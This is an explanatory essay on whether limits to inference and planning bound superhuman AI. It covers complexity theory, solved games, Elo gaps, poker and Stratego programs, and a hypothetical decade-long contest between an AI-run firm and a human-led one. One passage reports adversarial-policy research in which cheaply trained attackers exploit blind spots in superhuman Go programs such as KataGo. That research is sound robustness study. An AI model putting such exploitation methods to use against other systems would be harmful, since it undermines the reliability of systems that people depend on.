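# Limits on superhuman inference and long-horizon planning: how to judge whether they exist and where they bind

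## State the claim so that it can be tested

Limits on inference and planning are bounds on how well any system, human or machine, can work out what is true and choose what to do. They matter to the debate over advanced AI because many optimistic and pessimistic forecasts assume a machine that reasons or plans far better than people. Sceptics reply that no such machine is possible, citing theorems about hard computing problems, the unpredictability of weather and politics, or falling returns to computing power. Others accept that limits exist but place them far above human performance. Much of the argument is over claims too vague for evidence to settle.

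### Inference and planning

Inference means working out how probable the possible states of the world are, given evidence. Bayes' theorem does this by multiplying the prior probability of each possibility by the probability of the evidence if that possibility were true, then rescaling the results so they sum to one. Suppose a firm believes there is a 10% chance that a rival is preparing a new product. The rival then starts hiring heavily, which happens in 80% of cases when a launch is coming and 20% when none is.

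The calculation gives 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08 for a launch and 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18 for no launch, so the probability of a launch is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18) ≈ 31%.

A cleverer reasoner with the same numbers also gets 31%. To improve on that, it needs more evidence or better estimates of the 80% and the 20%.

Entropy measures how much uncertainty remains. For a set of probabilities p, it equals −Σ p log₂ p and is measured in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy, and a certain outcome has 0. The firm starts with 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the launch. Learning whether the rival is hiring reduces this to 0.36 bits on average, and no reasoner can reduce it further from that evidence alone. The irreducible error is the error that remains for an ideal reasoner with the same information.

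Planning means choosing actions for their effect on later outcomes. The standard model is the Markov decision process, which has five parts: a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′|s,a) for reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward R(s,a), and a horizon H, the number of steps to plan for. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The planner wants a policy, a rule that names an action for every state and step, with the highest expected total reward. It can find one by working backwards from the end:

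V_h(s) = max over a of [ R(s,a) + Σ P(s′|s,a) · V_{h−1}(s′) ], with V_0 = 0.

Here V_h(s) is the best expected reward obtainable from state s with h steps left, and the sum runs over all next states s′. The calculation takes little compute when there are few states, but that is seldom the case. Fifty yes-or-no facts about the world make about 10¹⁵ states.

In the partially observed version, the planner sees only signs of the state, such as the rival's hiring. It keeps a probability for every possible state, updates these by Bayes' theorem after each action and observation, and uses them to choose its next action. Planning therefore includes inference, and an action can be worth taking purely for what it reveals. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) describes the extreme case, an idealised agent called AIXI that plans in this way over every environment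 a computer could simulate. No agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI on average across those environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily. However, no computer can run AIXI exactly, and some agents outperform it in particular environments.

A closed-loop plan is a policy that responds to observations as they arrive, while an open-loop plan fixes all its actions in advance. The word "horizon" has several meanings. The planning horizon is how far ahead a plan extends, in steps or in time. The prediction horizon is the time after which a forecast is no better than the long-run average. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, uses "time horizon" to mean the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. These horizons can differ. For example, a sailor can plan an ocean crossing that lasts longer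 than any useful weather forecast.

### Hard problems and fitted curves

Computer scientists classify problems by how the work needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. P contains the yes-or-no questions that some algorithm can answer, even in the worst case, in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP contains the questions whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* illustrates the difference with the travelling salesman problem, which asks whether a round trip through a list of places exists within a given distance. Any short enough route proves that the answer is "yes", but failing to find one does not prove that it is "no". The problem is NP-complete, meaning that a fast algorithm for all its cases would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

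PSPACE is the set of questions that an algorithm can answer using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, however long it runs. A typical example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves, which depends on every reply to every move. PSPACE contains NP, which contains P.

Theorems about the hardness of planning usually rest on unproved conjectures, such as the conjecture that P and NP differ, and these can fail. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, but no one had proved it when the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reviewed the question in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026). He also pointed out that even with a proof, programs could still work well on the problems people care about. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each claimed to have disproved a stronger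 conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. *Shock, vindication, regret*, an AFP interview in The Standard, describes an independent review of the claims. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) treated the hypothesis as refuted but still put his confidence that P and NP differ at 96%.

A scaling law is a curve, fitted to data, that relates a system's performance to its computing power, training data or size. A common form is error = E + a·C^(−b), where C is computing power and E is the error that would remain however much computing power was added. If b is 0.1, halving the error above E takes about a thousand times as much computing power. Genewein and colleagues report that AI performance has often followed such curves, but they also cite cases where the simple curves broke down.

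### Three claims that people confuse

Someone who argues that machine planning has limits may be making any of three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that perfect performance is impossible, that large gains over humans are impossible, or that such gains would not matter in a contest.

Perfection is almost certainly impossible. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, combines the incompleteness of formal reasoning with the limits of prediction from finite-precision data, and concludes that an algorithmic agent cannot always verify its own maximal prediction horizon. Genewein and colleagues give a longer list of limits on any system, including the speed of light, the energy needed to erase information, experiments that only run in real time, imprecise measurements and undecidable problems. They add that the list does not easily settle whether a machine could achieve a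 given feat, such as curing ageing. This is because none of these limits is stated relative to human performance. Chess shows how little such limits can matter. No one has computed perfect play from the opening position, yet Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, note that the best human players cannot meaningfully compete with software on an ordinary laptop.

The claim that large gains over humans are impossible is much stronger, because it requires a limit close to the current human level. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, sees no reason to think that human intelligence is near a limit, or that any limit is far above it. He expects superhuman AI and argues only against runaway growth. In one of his examples, each generation of a system adds half the previous gain, so the total never exceeds double the starting level. Double the level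 of the best human experts would still be a large gain. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, allows that growth in AI capability will probably level off, but notes that it could do so many orders of magnitude above its starting point. Genewein and colleagues go further and call a plateau near human level unlikely, at least for collectives of AI systems, because more computing power makes machines faster and gives them more memory and more copies of themselves. That argument is reasonable for intelligence in general, but it leaves open how much room for improvement there is on any particular task.

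The third claim comes from Barak and Edelman. They accept that AI systems may come to far surpass people in many fields, but doubt that this would give the systems much of an edge in long-term strategy over people who have AI help of their own.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values (2026)* shows how easily the claims can be confused. It argues that computation alone is unlikely to confer near-omniscient power, and partly for that reason calls fears of an all-powerful superintelligence exaggerated. The premise is plausible, but to defeat human opponents a machine only needs to be sufficiently better than they are at whatever decides the contest. The paper's separate point, that new knowledge requires contact with the physical world, which takes time and resources, is more relevant because this requirement could slow a machine down at levels well short of omniscience.

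### How near the ceiling must be

Let h be the best human score on a task and c the ceiling, the best score any system could achieve. The headroom is c − h. If someone claims that a machine could beat people by a margin d, the ceiling refutes the claim only if the headroom is smaller than d. Showing that a ceiling exists, or that no machine can reach it, does not by itself refute the claim.

Sometimes a known solution is already close to the best possible. Eurasia Review reports that Keld Helsgaun found a route through 24,978 places in Sweden in March 2003, with a length of 855,597 units. By June, researchers had proved that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, so no intelligence could improve on Helsgaun's route by more than 69 units, less than a hundredth of one percent. Closing the remaining gap took until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on one computer,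 and the route turned out to be the shortest possible. Researchers could rule out a better planner because they had a known route and a bound for this particular map; the general hardness of the travelling salesman problem would not have been enough.

### What the claim has to specify

The claim "AI could never plan much better than people" cannot be tested as it stands. The table lists the details it lacks and supplies them for an invented delivery company.

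| To specify | Why it matters | Delivery example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Headroom differs from task to task, and so does the score that counts | Plan van routes; the score is total distance |
| Problem size | Hardness theorems concern growth with size; small cases may be easy | 1,000 stops, 20 vans |
| Tolerated error | An exact optimum may be out of reach when a near-optimum is cheap | Only an average saving of 5% or more counts as "much better" |
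| Information available | Extra data can pass for better reasoning | Both sides get the same orders and road distances the evening before |
| Resources | Time, computing power, staff and tools all change the result | One hour each; one workstation for the program; no routing software for the dispatchers |
| Opponent | A rival adapts to a plan, a road network does not | None |
| Planning horizon | Uncertainty may grow with every step | One day |

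Suppose experienced dispatchers without routing software plan routes for 20 vans and 1,000 stops. The testable claim is that no program on one workstation, given the same orders and distances and one hour to work, can plan routes that are on average at least 5% shorter. This is probably false, and a week of trials would largely settle it. If the dispatchers had good routing software, the claim might well be true, because their routes could already be within 5% of the optimum. A mathematician could then confirm it without testing any rival program, by proving a lower bound on total distance, as the Swedish team did.

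So the verdict can depend on a single row of the table, and the row on resources causes the most trouble in arguments about superhuman AI. People perform better with better tools, so "human level" changes as tools improve. Genewein and colleagues point out that, at the extreme, people could match a superintelligence on any task by building one and asking it. They therefore fix the comparison by requiring a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010.

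### The test claim

A harder case, closer to what people worry about, is the claim that "a machine system could run a ten-year strategy against well-advised human rivals and reliably win". One of Barak and Edelman's examples of a long-term goal also spans ten years: a strategy to maximise a company's market value over the next decade. They also imagine a suitable contest, between a firm run entirely by AI and a firm whose human chief executive has AI engineers and advisers. "Well-advised" should therefore mean that the human side may use AI for analysis, engineering and advice, while people choose the strategy. A machine could meet the 2010 standard and still lose to rivals with current tools.

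The remaining terms can follow the table. Both firms start with equal capital and comparable market positions, in an industry with several other competitors. Each knows what is public and whatever else it can lawfully find out, and each may revise its plans at any time. The firm with the higher market value after ten years wins. "Reliably" could mean winning nine contests out of ten, which a given side would do only about 1% of the time if the two were equally matched.

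Winning nine times in ten is a demanding standard, and how demanding depends on the structure of the contest. If ten years of business amounted to 101 separate and equally important rounds, a machine with a 55% chance of winning each round would win most of them about 84% of the time, which is still short of the standard. If two or three unforeseeable events decided the outcome, even a far better planner might do little better than chance. Nobody has run ten such contests, and waiting for them would take a decade, so any judgement has to rest on indirect evidence.

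That evidence calls for a series of checks. The first is headroom, meaning how far people are from the best possible performance on tasks like those a strategy involves. The second is what the hardness theorems prove and whether they apply to the problem at hand. The third is how far ahead anyone can predict physical systems and human affairs, and whether a winning plan needs such predictions. The remaining checks concern AI systems themselves: whether a scaling law is evidence of a ceiling, whether a planning failure is specific to one generation of models, and what failure rates on long tasks imply for longer ones.

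## Measure how far people are from the best possible

To measure headroom, a researcher needs the best human score and the best possible score, or ceiling. The human score is usually easy to find because people already play tournaments and plan routes. The ceiling is harder to find, and researchers have computed it exactly for only a few tasks. They can set upper and lower bounds on it for some others, but for most tasks the only guide is the best performance so far.

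### A known optimum

Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved in *Checkers Is Solved* that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, so the best possible result in checkers is known exactly. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. The team first worked backwards from finished games to compute the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. This resembles the backward calculation for a Markov decision process, except that an opponent chooses every second move. They then searched forwards from the start of the game to connect it to that database. The result is a strategy that never loses. Researchers call this a weak solution because it doesn't cover every possible position, as a strong solution would.

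Human experts had understood the game fairly well. Grandmasters had suspected for decades that it was a draw, and when the team compared its main lines with published human analysis, it found only unimportant errors in the human work. But some expert mistakes lasted a long time. Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence* describes a position that masters had for 97 years considered a certain win for White, until the team's program, Chinook, refuted them in less than a second. Slides from the University of Alberta show what is apparently the same position and give the correct result as a draw.

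*Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) claims a weak solution for Othello, which has about 10²⁸ positions, and finds that perfect play by both sides also leads to a draw, as experts had predicted. The proof required solving about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares. Takizawa says the result only just meets the standard for a weak solution, because some positions still take a lot of computing to play correctly. He cannot rule out hardware faults, but thinks it very unlikely that one would change the result.

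Measuring how far people are from the best possible play requires counting their errors, which neither proof does. A draw is the best result anyone can get against a perfect opponent, but people make mistakes, so a strong player can beat them. A strategy that never loses may not exploit those mistakes, and Takizawa does not guarantee that his program will.

*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) compares human moves in chess endgames with perfect play. It uses a tablebase, which lists the result of perfect play from every position with up to six pieces. The positions studied came from about 200 million online amateur games and a million tournament games between top players. A move counted as a blunder only if it worsened the result under perfect play, for example by turning a win into a draw.

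Let β be the share of legal moves in a position that are blunders. The researchers modelled a player as c times more likely to choose any given sound move than any given blunder, which gives

blunder rate = β / (c − (c − 1)β).

The best fit was c ≈ 15 for the amateurs and c ≈ 100 for the top players. If half the legal moves are blunders, the amateurs' blunder rate is 0.5 / (15 − 7) ≈ 6% and the top players' rate is 0.5 / (100 − 49.5) ≈ 1%. If 90% are blunders, the rates rise to about 38% and 8%. Time limits may explain some of the difference, since many amateurs had only three minutes for a whole game. Still, the top players made game-changing errors in simplified positions that chess textbooks cover at length. In a few common positions, stronger amateurs blundered more often than weaker ones.

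### A bounded optimum

In the travelling salesman problem, a known route and a lower bound can bracket the length of the shortest route, as they did for the tour of Sweden. One simple lower bound is half the total length of the two shortest roads at every place. No round trip can be shorter than this, because every round trip uses two roads at each place. The total is halved because it counts each road in the trip twice, once at each end. Researchers get much tighter bounds in a similar way, by dropping some of the rules for a valid route and solving the easier problem that remains.

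Suppose a dispatcher plans a route of 108 km, a program finds one of 103 km, and the lower bound is 100 km. The dispatcher's headroom is then at least 5 km, because the program has found a route that much shorter, and at most 8 km. No planner could save 10 km, even though nobody knows the best route.

These brackets can be very narrow for large problems. According to *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on Gwern.net, researchers have solved problems of up to 85,900 cities exactly, and by 2007 had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the optimum. A 10,000 km route that close to the optimum could be shortened by less than 5 km.

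How much room there is to improve on a route depends on the size of the map and the tools people have. A map of 12 places has about 20 million possible round trips. A computer can check them all, and a careful person with a pencil may well find the best one or something close to it. With 1.9 million cities, just writing down a route at one city per second would take a person 22 days without a break. On the large map, an unaided person therefore has enormous room to improve, but a person with the solver's tour could shorten it by at most 0.0474%.

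### An unknown optimum

Nobody has solved chess, so the best available comparison is between the strongest people and the strongest programs. Chess players use the Elo system, which turns results into ratings. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score per game is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, gives 2882 as the highest human rating ever, reached by Magnus Carlsen, and puts the best programs above 3600. A gap of 718 points gives the program an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−1.795)) ≈ 0.984. Over 100 games, Carlsen at his peak could expect about 1.6 points, or roughly three draws and 97 losses. This is only a rough estimate, because people mostly play people and programs mostly play programs, so few games connect the two sets of ratings.

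The rating gap between people and the best programs is a minimum estimate of how far people are from perfect play. Ratings come from games between existing players, so they cannot measure how much better perfect play would be. Superhuman programs have also had room to improve. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. Within 24 hours it reached a superhuman level at chess, shogi and Go, and it beat a champion program in each. *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013) reports positions in a smaller version of chess that Stockfish, a leading chess program, misjudged.

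The human score also changes. Stafford describes a study by Strittmatter and colleagues, who compared the moves in 125 years of professional games with the moves Stockfish preferred. Agreement rose over time, and rose faster among players born after about 1980, who could learn with strong programs at home. This probably reflects better play, but agreement is an imperfect measure because, as Anderson and colleagues point out, a program may prefer one of two moves that lead to the same result.

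### Hidden information

Poker is closer to business than chess is, because poker players and business rivals hide information from each other, while chess players can see the whole board. If a player bets only on strong hands, opponents soon start to fold, so it is worth bluffing sometimes. The value of a bluff depends on how often the player bluffs, so a good plan has to specify how often to make each move as well as which moves to make.

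Programs mastered poker first. Brown and Sandholm published a superhuman program for two-player poker, Libratus, in 2018 and one for multiplayer poker, Pluribus, in 2019. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues explain in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) that the most successful earlier methods did not carry over to every game because they needed more computation as the amount of hidden information grew. A player in Texas hold'em can have 1,326 possible hands, while Stratego, a board game in which each side secretly arranges 40 pieces, has more than 10³³ possible arrangements. DeepNash, the Stratego program in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), reached the level of human experts but did not surpass the best players.

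Sokota and colleagues' program, Ataraxos, did. It learned by playing against itself, and a second network learned to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos samples likely arrangements of those pieces, plays out candidate moves against them and shifts its choice towards the moves that did well. In 2025 it played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and the program did not adapt to him. It also played 40 games against people attending that year's world championship.

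*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports similar success in a real-time strategy game with hidden information. The program beat the two strongest human players after seven days of training on four graphics processors. The table converts all these results into Elo gaps by solving the Elo formula for the gap: gap = 400 × log₁₀(E / (1 − E)).

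| Program's opponent | Wins–losses–draws | Score | Equivalent Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niemeijer, Stratego | 15–1–4 | 85% | about 300 |
| Championship attendees, Stratego | 38–2–0 | 95% | about 510 |
| One of the top two, Generals.io | 189–67–0 | 74% | about 180 |
| The other, Generals.io | 32–18–0 | 64% | about 100 |

All of these programs are superhuman, but their margins vary widely, and their margins against top players are smaller than the estimated margin in chess. Ataraxos won 75% of its games against Niemeijer, which is below the nine wins in ten that would count as winning "reliably" in the ten-year business contest. This may be partly because good Stratego play involves randomness and risk, so strong players lose to each other more often than they would at chess. Hidden information can limit how reliably anyone wins, even when people have plenty of room to improve.

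### What these games have that most tasks lack

The rules of these games are fixed and complete, so a program can list every legal move and determine exactly who won. It can also simulate games with little compute. Straka and colleagues' simulator produces over 40 million frames per second on one graphics processor, which would be over 40,000 games per second if each game lasted 1,000 frames. The program can lose these games without consequence, and it can reset a game to the same position to try different moves and compare the results.

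A company gets one attempt at a ten-year strategy. It cannot go back to the third year and try another product, and laws, technology and competitors change along the way. Sokota and colleagues limit their conclusion to problems for which someone can build a fast and accurate simulator.

These differences make it harder for a machine to reach the ceiling, but they do not narrow the gap between the ceiling and human performance. Executives cannot replay a decade either, and with so little feedback they may be further from the best possible strategy than chess champions are from perfect chess. The games are therefore good evidence that human experts can be far from the optimum even after centuries of study. They are much weaker evidence that a machine could close the gap in business, where it would have to learn from a few ambiguous results.

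### Superhuman on average, unsound in places

Even extensive practice can leave serious weaknesses. The Go program ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals, yet it often mishandled ladders, a pattern that beginners learn, according to *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025).

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found a larger problem in KataGo, a stronger program. They trained an opponent solely to beat it, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Human amateurs could beat this opponent, but it won over 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won by steering KataGo into an unusual kind of position that KataGo misjudged. More search helped, but KataGo still lost 72% of games when it examined ten million positions per move.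 Human experts learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without computer help.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences: versions of KataGo trained on examples of the attack, nine rounds of alternating attack and defence, and a Go program built on a different type of neural network. None stopped newly trained attackers. After the nine rounds, a new attacker trained with less than 5% of the defender's training compute won 81% of its games, although it did worse when the defender searched more. The researchers suspect that self-play is partly to blame, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore the positions it misjudges.

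The Go programs still play far better than people in ordinary games, but the attacks show that they remain well below perfect play. The ceiling in Go is therefore higher than their results against professionals suggest. The attacks also matter for the ten-year contest, because human rivals could win by finding one serious weakness without being better strategists overall. However, the attackers could query and practise against an unchanging copy of KataGo as often as they liked. A competitor might get such access to a publicly available AI system, but probably not to a private one.

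### Where little room is left

Some tasks leave almost no room for a better player. Two attentive adults can draw every game of noughts and crosses, so a superintelligence could do no better against a perfect opponent. In checkers, Marion Tinsley, whom Schaeffer and colleagues call the greatest player ever, lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. Nearly all his opponents were human, and a perfect program would have been a harder test, but he was probably close to the best possible result of never losing.

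Headroom can also vary within a single game. According to Anderson and colleagues' model, top chess players blunder about 0.1% of the time in endgame positions where only 10% of the legal moves are blunders, and 8% of the time where 90% are. Some inference problems also have no headroom, such as the firm's 31% estimate of a rival's launch. How often real forecasts have no headroom is a separate empirical question.

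A ten-year business strategy would include tasks at both extremes. Van routes planned with good software may already be almost as good as possible. Nobody has a comparable bound for choosing which markets to enter, so a claim that executives are already close to the best possible strategy would need separate evidence.

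## Check what the hardness theorems prove

A general theorem about inference or planning might settle whether a machine could do much better than people, even where nobody can measure the room for improvement. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, argues for starting with such theorems because intelligence has no technical definition, while computational complexity defines hardness exactly. The theorems are exact, but each holds only under stated conditions, and an argument that leaves out those conditions can prove far less than it seems to.

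Most hardness proofs use a reduction, which is a fast way to translate every case of one problem, A, into a case of another, B. "Fast" means in polynomial time, the standard that defines P. A fast algorithm for B would then also solve A quickly, so if A is hard, B must be hard too. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. It is complete for a class if it belongs to that class and every other problem in the class reduces to it. These proofs establish worst-case hardness, which means every algorithm needs impractical resources on some inputs, though perhaps not on typical ones.

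### Inference

A Bayesian network is a compact description of how uncertain facts depend on each other. Each fact is a node, and the facts that directly influence it, called its parents, have arrows pointing to it. A table gives the node's probability for each combination of its parents' values. In the example of the rival firm, an arrow would run from "planning a launch" to "hiring heavily", and the table for "hiring heavily" would hold the 80% and the 20%. For 50 yes-or-no facts with at most three parents each, the tables need at most 400 numbers, instead of one for each of the roughly 10¹⁵ possible states.

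Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in these networks is NP-hard. The proof is a reduction from 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem about logical formulas. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables, or their negations, with "or". The question is whether any setting of the variables makes every clause true. Here is a small formula:

(A or B or C) and (not A or not B or C)

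To translate it into a Bayesian network:

1. Make A, B and C nodes without parents, each true with probability 1/2.
2. Add a node for each clause, with A, B and C as its parents. Its table gives probability 1 where the clause is true and 0 where it is false.
3. Add a node S that is true exactly when both clause nodes are true.

There are eight equally likely settings of A, B and C. The first clause fails only when all three are false, and the second only when A and B are true and C is false. The other six settings satisfy the formula, so the probability of S is 6/8 = 0.75. In general, for n variables,

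P(S = true) = (number of settings that satisfy the formula) / 2ⁿ.

This probability is above zero exactly when some setting satisfies the formula. For a longer formula, a chain of "and" nodes combines the clauses two at a time. A formula with n variables and m clauses then needs only n + 2m − 1 nodes, so the translation is quick even for thousands of clauses. Anyone who could always compute the probability of S quickly could also quickly solve 3-SAT and every other problem in NP.

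Multiplying the probability of S by 2ⁿ also gives the number of settings that satisfy the formula. Such counting problems form the class #P, which is at least as hard as NP and probably harder. Dan Roth proved in 1996 that exact inference is #P-complete.

Guaranteed approximations can also be hard. An algorithm that always came within a factor of two of the true probability would have to answer zero when no setting satisfies the formula and more than zero when one does, so it would solve 3-SAT. In 1993, Paul Dagum and Michael Luby considered a looser standard that lets the estimate be off by a fixed amount. Always answering "50%" guarantees an error of at most 1/2, and they proved that guaranteeing any fixed error below 1/2 is NP-hard when estimating a probability given some evidence.

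The same network shows why. Given the evidence that S is true, the algorithm estimates the probability that A is true. If the estimate is at least 1/2, the true probability must be above zero, so at least one satisfying setting has A true, and the algorithm can fix A as true. If the estimate is below 1/2, the true probability must be below one, so the algorithm can fix A as false. It then estimates the probability of B with A fixed, and so on. After n estimates it has a complete setting, which will satisfy the formula if any setting does.

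This theorem depends on the evidence. Without evidence, a program can simulate the network repeatedly and count the results. About 18,500 runs are enough to estimate the probability of any one node to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however large the network is. When the evidence is rare, simple simulation is useless because almost every run contradicts it.

### Planning

STRIPS, a planning language from the early 1970s, describes the world as a set of yes-or-no facts. For each action, it lists the facts that must hold beforehand and the facts that the action changes. The planner has complete information, nothing happens by chance, and there is no opponent. Even so, Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether some sequence of actions reaches a given goal is PSPACE-complete.

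Planning is hard partly because the shortest plan can be enormous. For example, a planner might have to turn on 50 numbered switches that all start off. It can turn on a switch only when every lower-numbered switch is on, and doing so turns all the lower ones off. Getting all 50 on takes 2⁵⁰ − 1 actions, or about 36 million years at one per second, although the rules fit in two sentences. If the plan's length is limited to a fixed power of the length of the problem's description, deciding whether a plan exists is in NP, because a computer can quickly check a plan that short. The full PSPACE result therefore depends on plans far longer than any firm could carry out.

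Hidden information makes planning hard even over short horizons. In 1987, Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis asked whether any policy for a Markov decision process achieves a target expected reward. If the planner can see the current state, and the input lists every state, the planner can answer the question in polynomial time by working backwards from the end. If the planner sees only signs of the state, the question is PSPACE-complete, even when the horizon is no longer than the number of states. The planner may need a different action for every history of observations, and with two possible observations per step, 40 steps produce about a trillion histories. Of these planning results, this one is closest to the situation of a firm with a ten-year strategy.

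Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that the problem becomes undecidable when there is no final step. No algorithm, however long it runs, can correctly determine in every case whether some policy beats a given target. Walsh points out that no increase in computing power can make an undecidable problem decidable. But the theorem concerns exact answers over an endless future. If each year's reward counts for 10% less than the previous year's, everything after year 66 contributes less than 0.1% of the largest possible total. A planner could ignore those years and still find a policy very close to the best, although the exact question would remain undecidable.

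Daniel Bernstein, Robert Givan, Neil Immerman and Shlomo Zilberstein (2002) studied planning for a team whose members share one goal but see different things and cannot freely tell each other what they see. They proved that deciding whether the team has a good enough joint policy over a finite horizon is NEXP-complete. NEXP contains the questions whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in exponential time, so the proofs may be exponentially long. Suppose two branch managers each choose between two actions every month and then receive one of two signals. Over five months, each manager has 2³¹ possible policies, which makes about 5 × 10¹⁸ combinations. The managers cannot simply work backwards from the end, because one manager's best action depends on what the other would do after signals that the first never sees.

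The table sets out these results. All of them concern worst cases.

| Problem | Class | What this means for running time | Conjecture needed to rule out a polynomial-time algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference in a Bayesian network | #P-complete | Known general methods can take exponential time | P ≠ NP is enough |
| Estimating a probability given evidence, with guaranteed error below 1/2 | NP-hard | As above | P ≠ NP; for algorithms that use random numbers, a slightly stronger conjecture |
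| Planning with visible, listed states and a finite horizon | In P | Polynomial in the number of states | Not applicable: a polynomial-time algorithm exists |
| STRIPS planning | PSPACE-complete | Known general methods can take exponential time, and so can writing out the plan | P ≠ PSPACE |
| Planning with hidden states, finite horizon | PSPACE-complete | Known general methods can take exponential time | P ≠ PSPACE |
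| Planning with hidden states, infinite horizon | Undecidable | No algorithm answers every case, whatever its running time | None |
| Team planning with separate observations, finite horizon | NEXP-complete | Exponential time may not be enough; known methods can take doubly exponential time | None |

The team result needs no conjecture because researchers have proved that P and NEXP differ. The PSPACE results rest on a safer conjecture than the NP results do, because P and PSPACE must differ if P and NP do, and could differ even if P and NP are equal.

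If P equalled NP, the effects would extend well beyond AI. Quanta Magazine (2023) lists optimising global shipping routes, breaking the best encryption and automating mathematical proofs among the tasks that would become easy. A proof in either direction seems far off. A June post on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) explains that the only known way to handle polynomial-time algorithms in general is to simulate them, and that simulation cannot settle the question. Even the recent claims against the Exponential Time Hypothesis would not change the table. That hypothesis concerns how far beyond polynomial time 3-SAT must go, so if it is false, the hardest cases might take less than exponential time and still be out of reach.

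### The same limits for people

These theorems cover every algorithm, so they limit people as well as machines if human thought is an ordinary kind of computation. According to *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, cognitive scientists generally assume that human thought has to obey such limits. A theory in which reasoning took millions of years, or needed more particles than the universe contains, could not plausibly describe how people think. *From Empirical Problem-Solving to Theoretical Problem-Finding Perspectives on the Cognitive Sciences* applies the same constraint to both natural and artificial systems.

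Roger Penrose, a notable dissenter, holds that human cognition may be a process that no Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can reproduce, as Guerzhoy (2026) describes his position in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*. If that were right, a theorem about algorithms could limit machines without limiting people. People would then have to show an advantage somewhere, for example by reliably solving large 3-SAT formulas on which every program fails.

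Without such an advantage, a hardness theorem gives little information about the headroom above human performance, because human executives don't solve PSPACE-complete problems exactly either.

The team result might favour machines. Employees have to summarise what they know in meetings and reports, and leave a lot out. Copies of an AI system that instantly shared every observation would amount to a single planner facing hidden states, and their problem would drop from NEXP to PSPACE. Real copies would have limited bandwidth, so they would probably gain only part of this benefit.

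### Universal prediction

Some sceptics look for a limit in the theory of ideal reasoning. Solomonoff induction, devised by Ray Solomonoff in the 1960s, predicts the next item in any sequence by considering every program that could have produced the data so far and giving shorter programs more weight. It quickly learns to predict any sequence that a program can generate, but no computer can run it, because no algorithm can always determine which programs will produce more output and which will run forever without producing any. No computer can run AIXI exactly either, because it uses the same method to predict the results of its actions, and neither result depends on a conjecture.

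A computable method might still come close. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) investigated how simple such a method could be. He considered endless sequences of 0s and 1s that a program can generate. A predictor sees the sequence one digit at a time and guesses the next. It "learns" the sequence if it makes no mistakes after some point. It may use unlimited time, memory and data. The complexity of a sequence, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it, and the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions.

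Every computable predictor fails completely on some sequence. Running the predictor and making each digit the opposite of its guess produces such a sequence. For example, a predictor that first guesses 0 and then repeats the last digit it saw gets every digit of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on wrong. A slightly better predictor would catch this simple pattern, but it would fail on a different sequence constructed the same way. Random guessing helps little, because there is still a sequence on which the predictor gets only about half the digits right.

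The program that generates the defeating sequence consists of the predictor plus a short instruction to reverse its output. So the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor:

K(sequence) < K(predictor) + c,

where c is a constant. Now take a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity n or less. It cannot learn the sequence that defeats it, so that sequence must have complexity above n. It follows that

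K(predictor) > n − c.

A predictor that can learn everything up to a high level of complexity must therefore be complex itself. Legg also proved that such predictors exist and need to be only slightly more complex than the most complex things they can learn. He extended the first result to agents that learn by trial and error to maximise a reward, since they have to predict the results of their actions.

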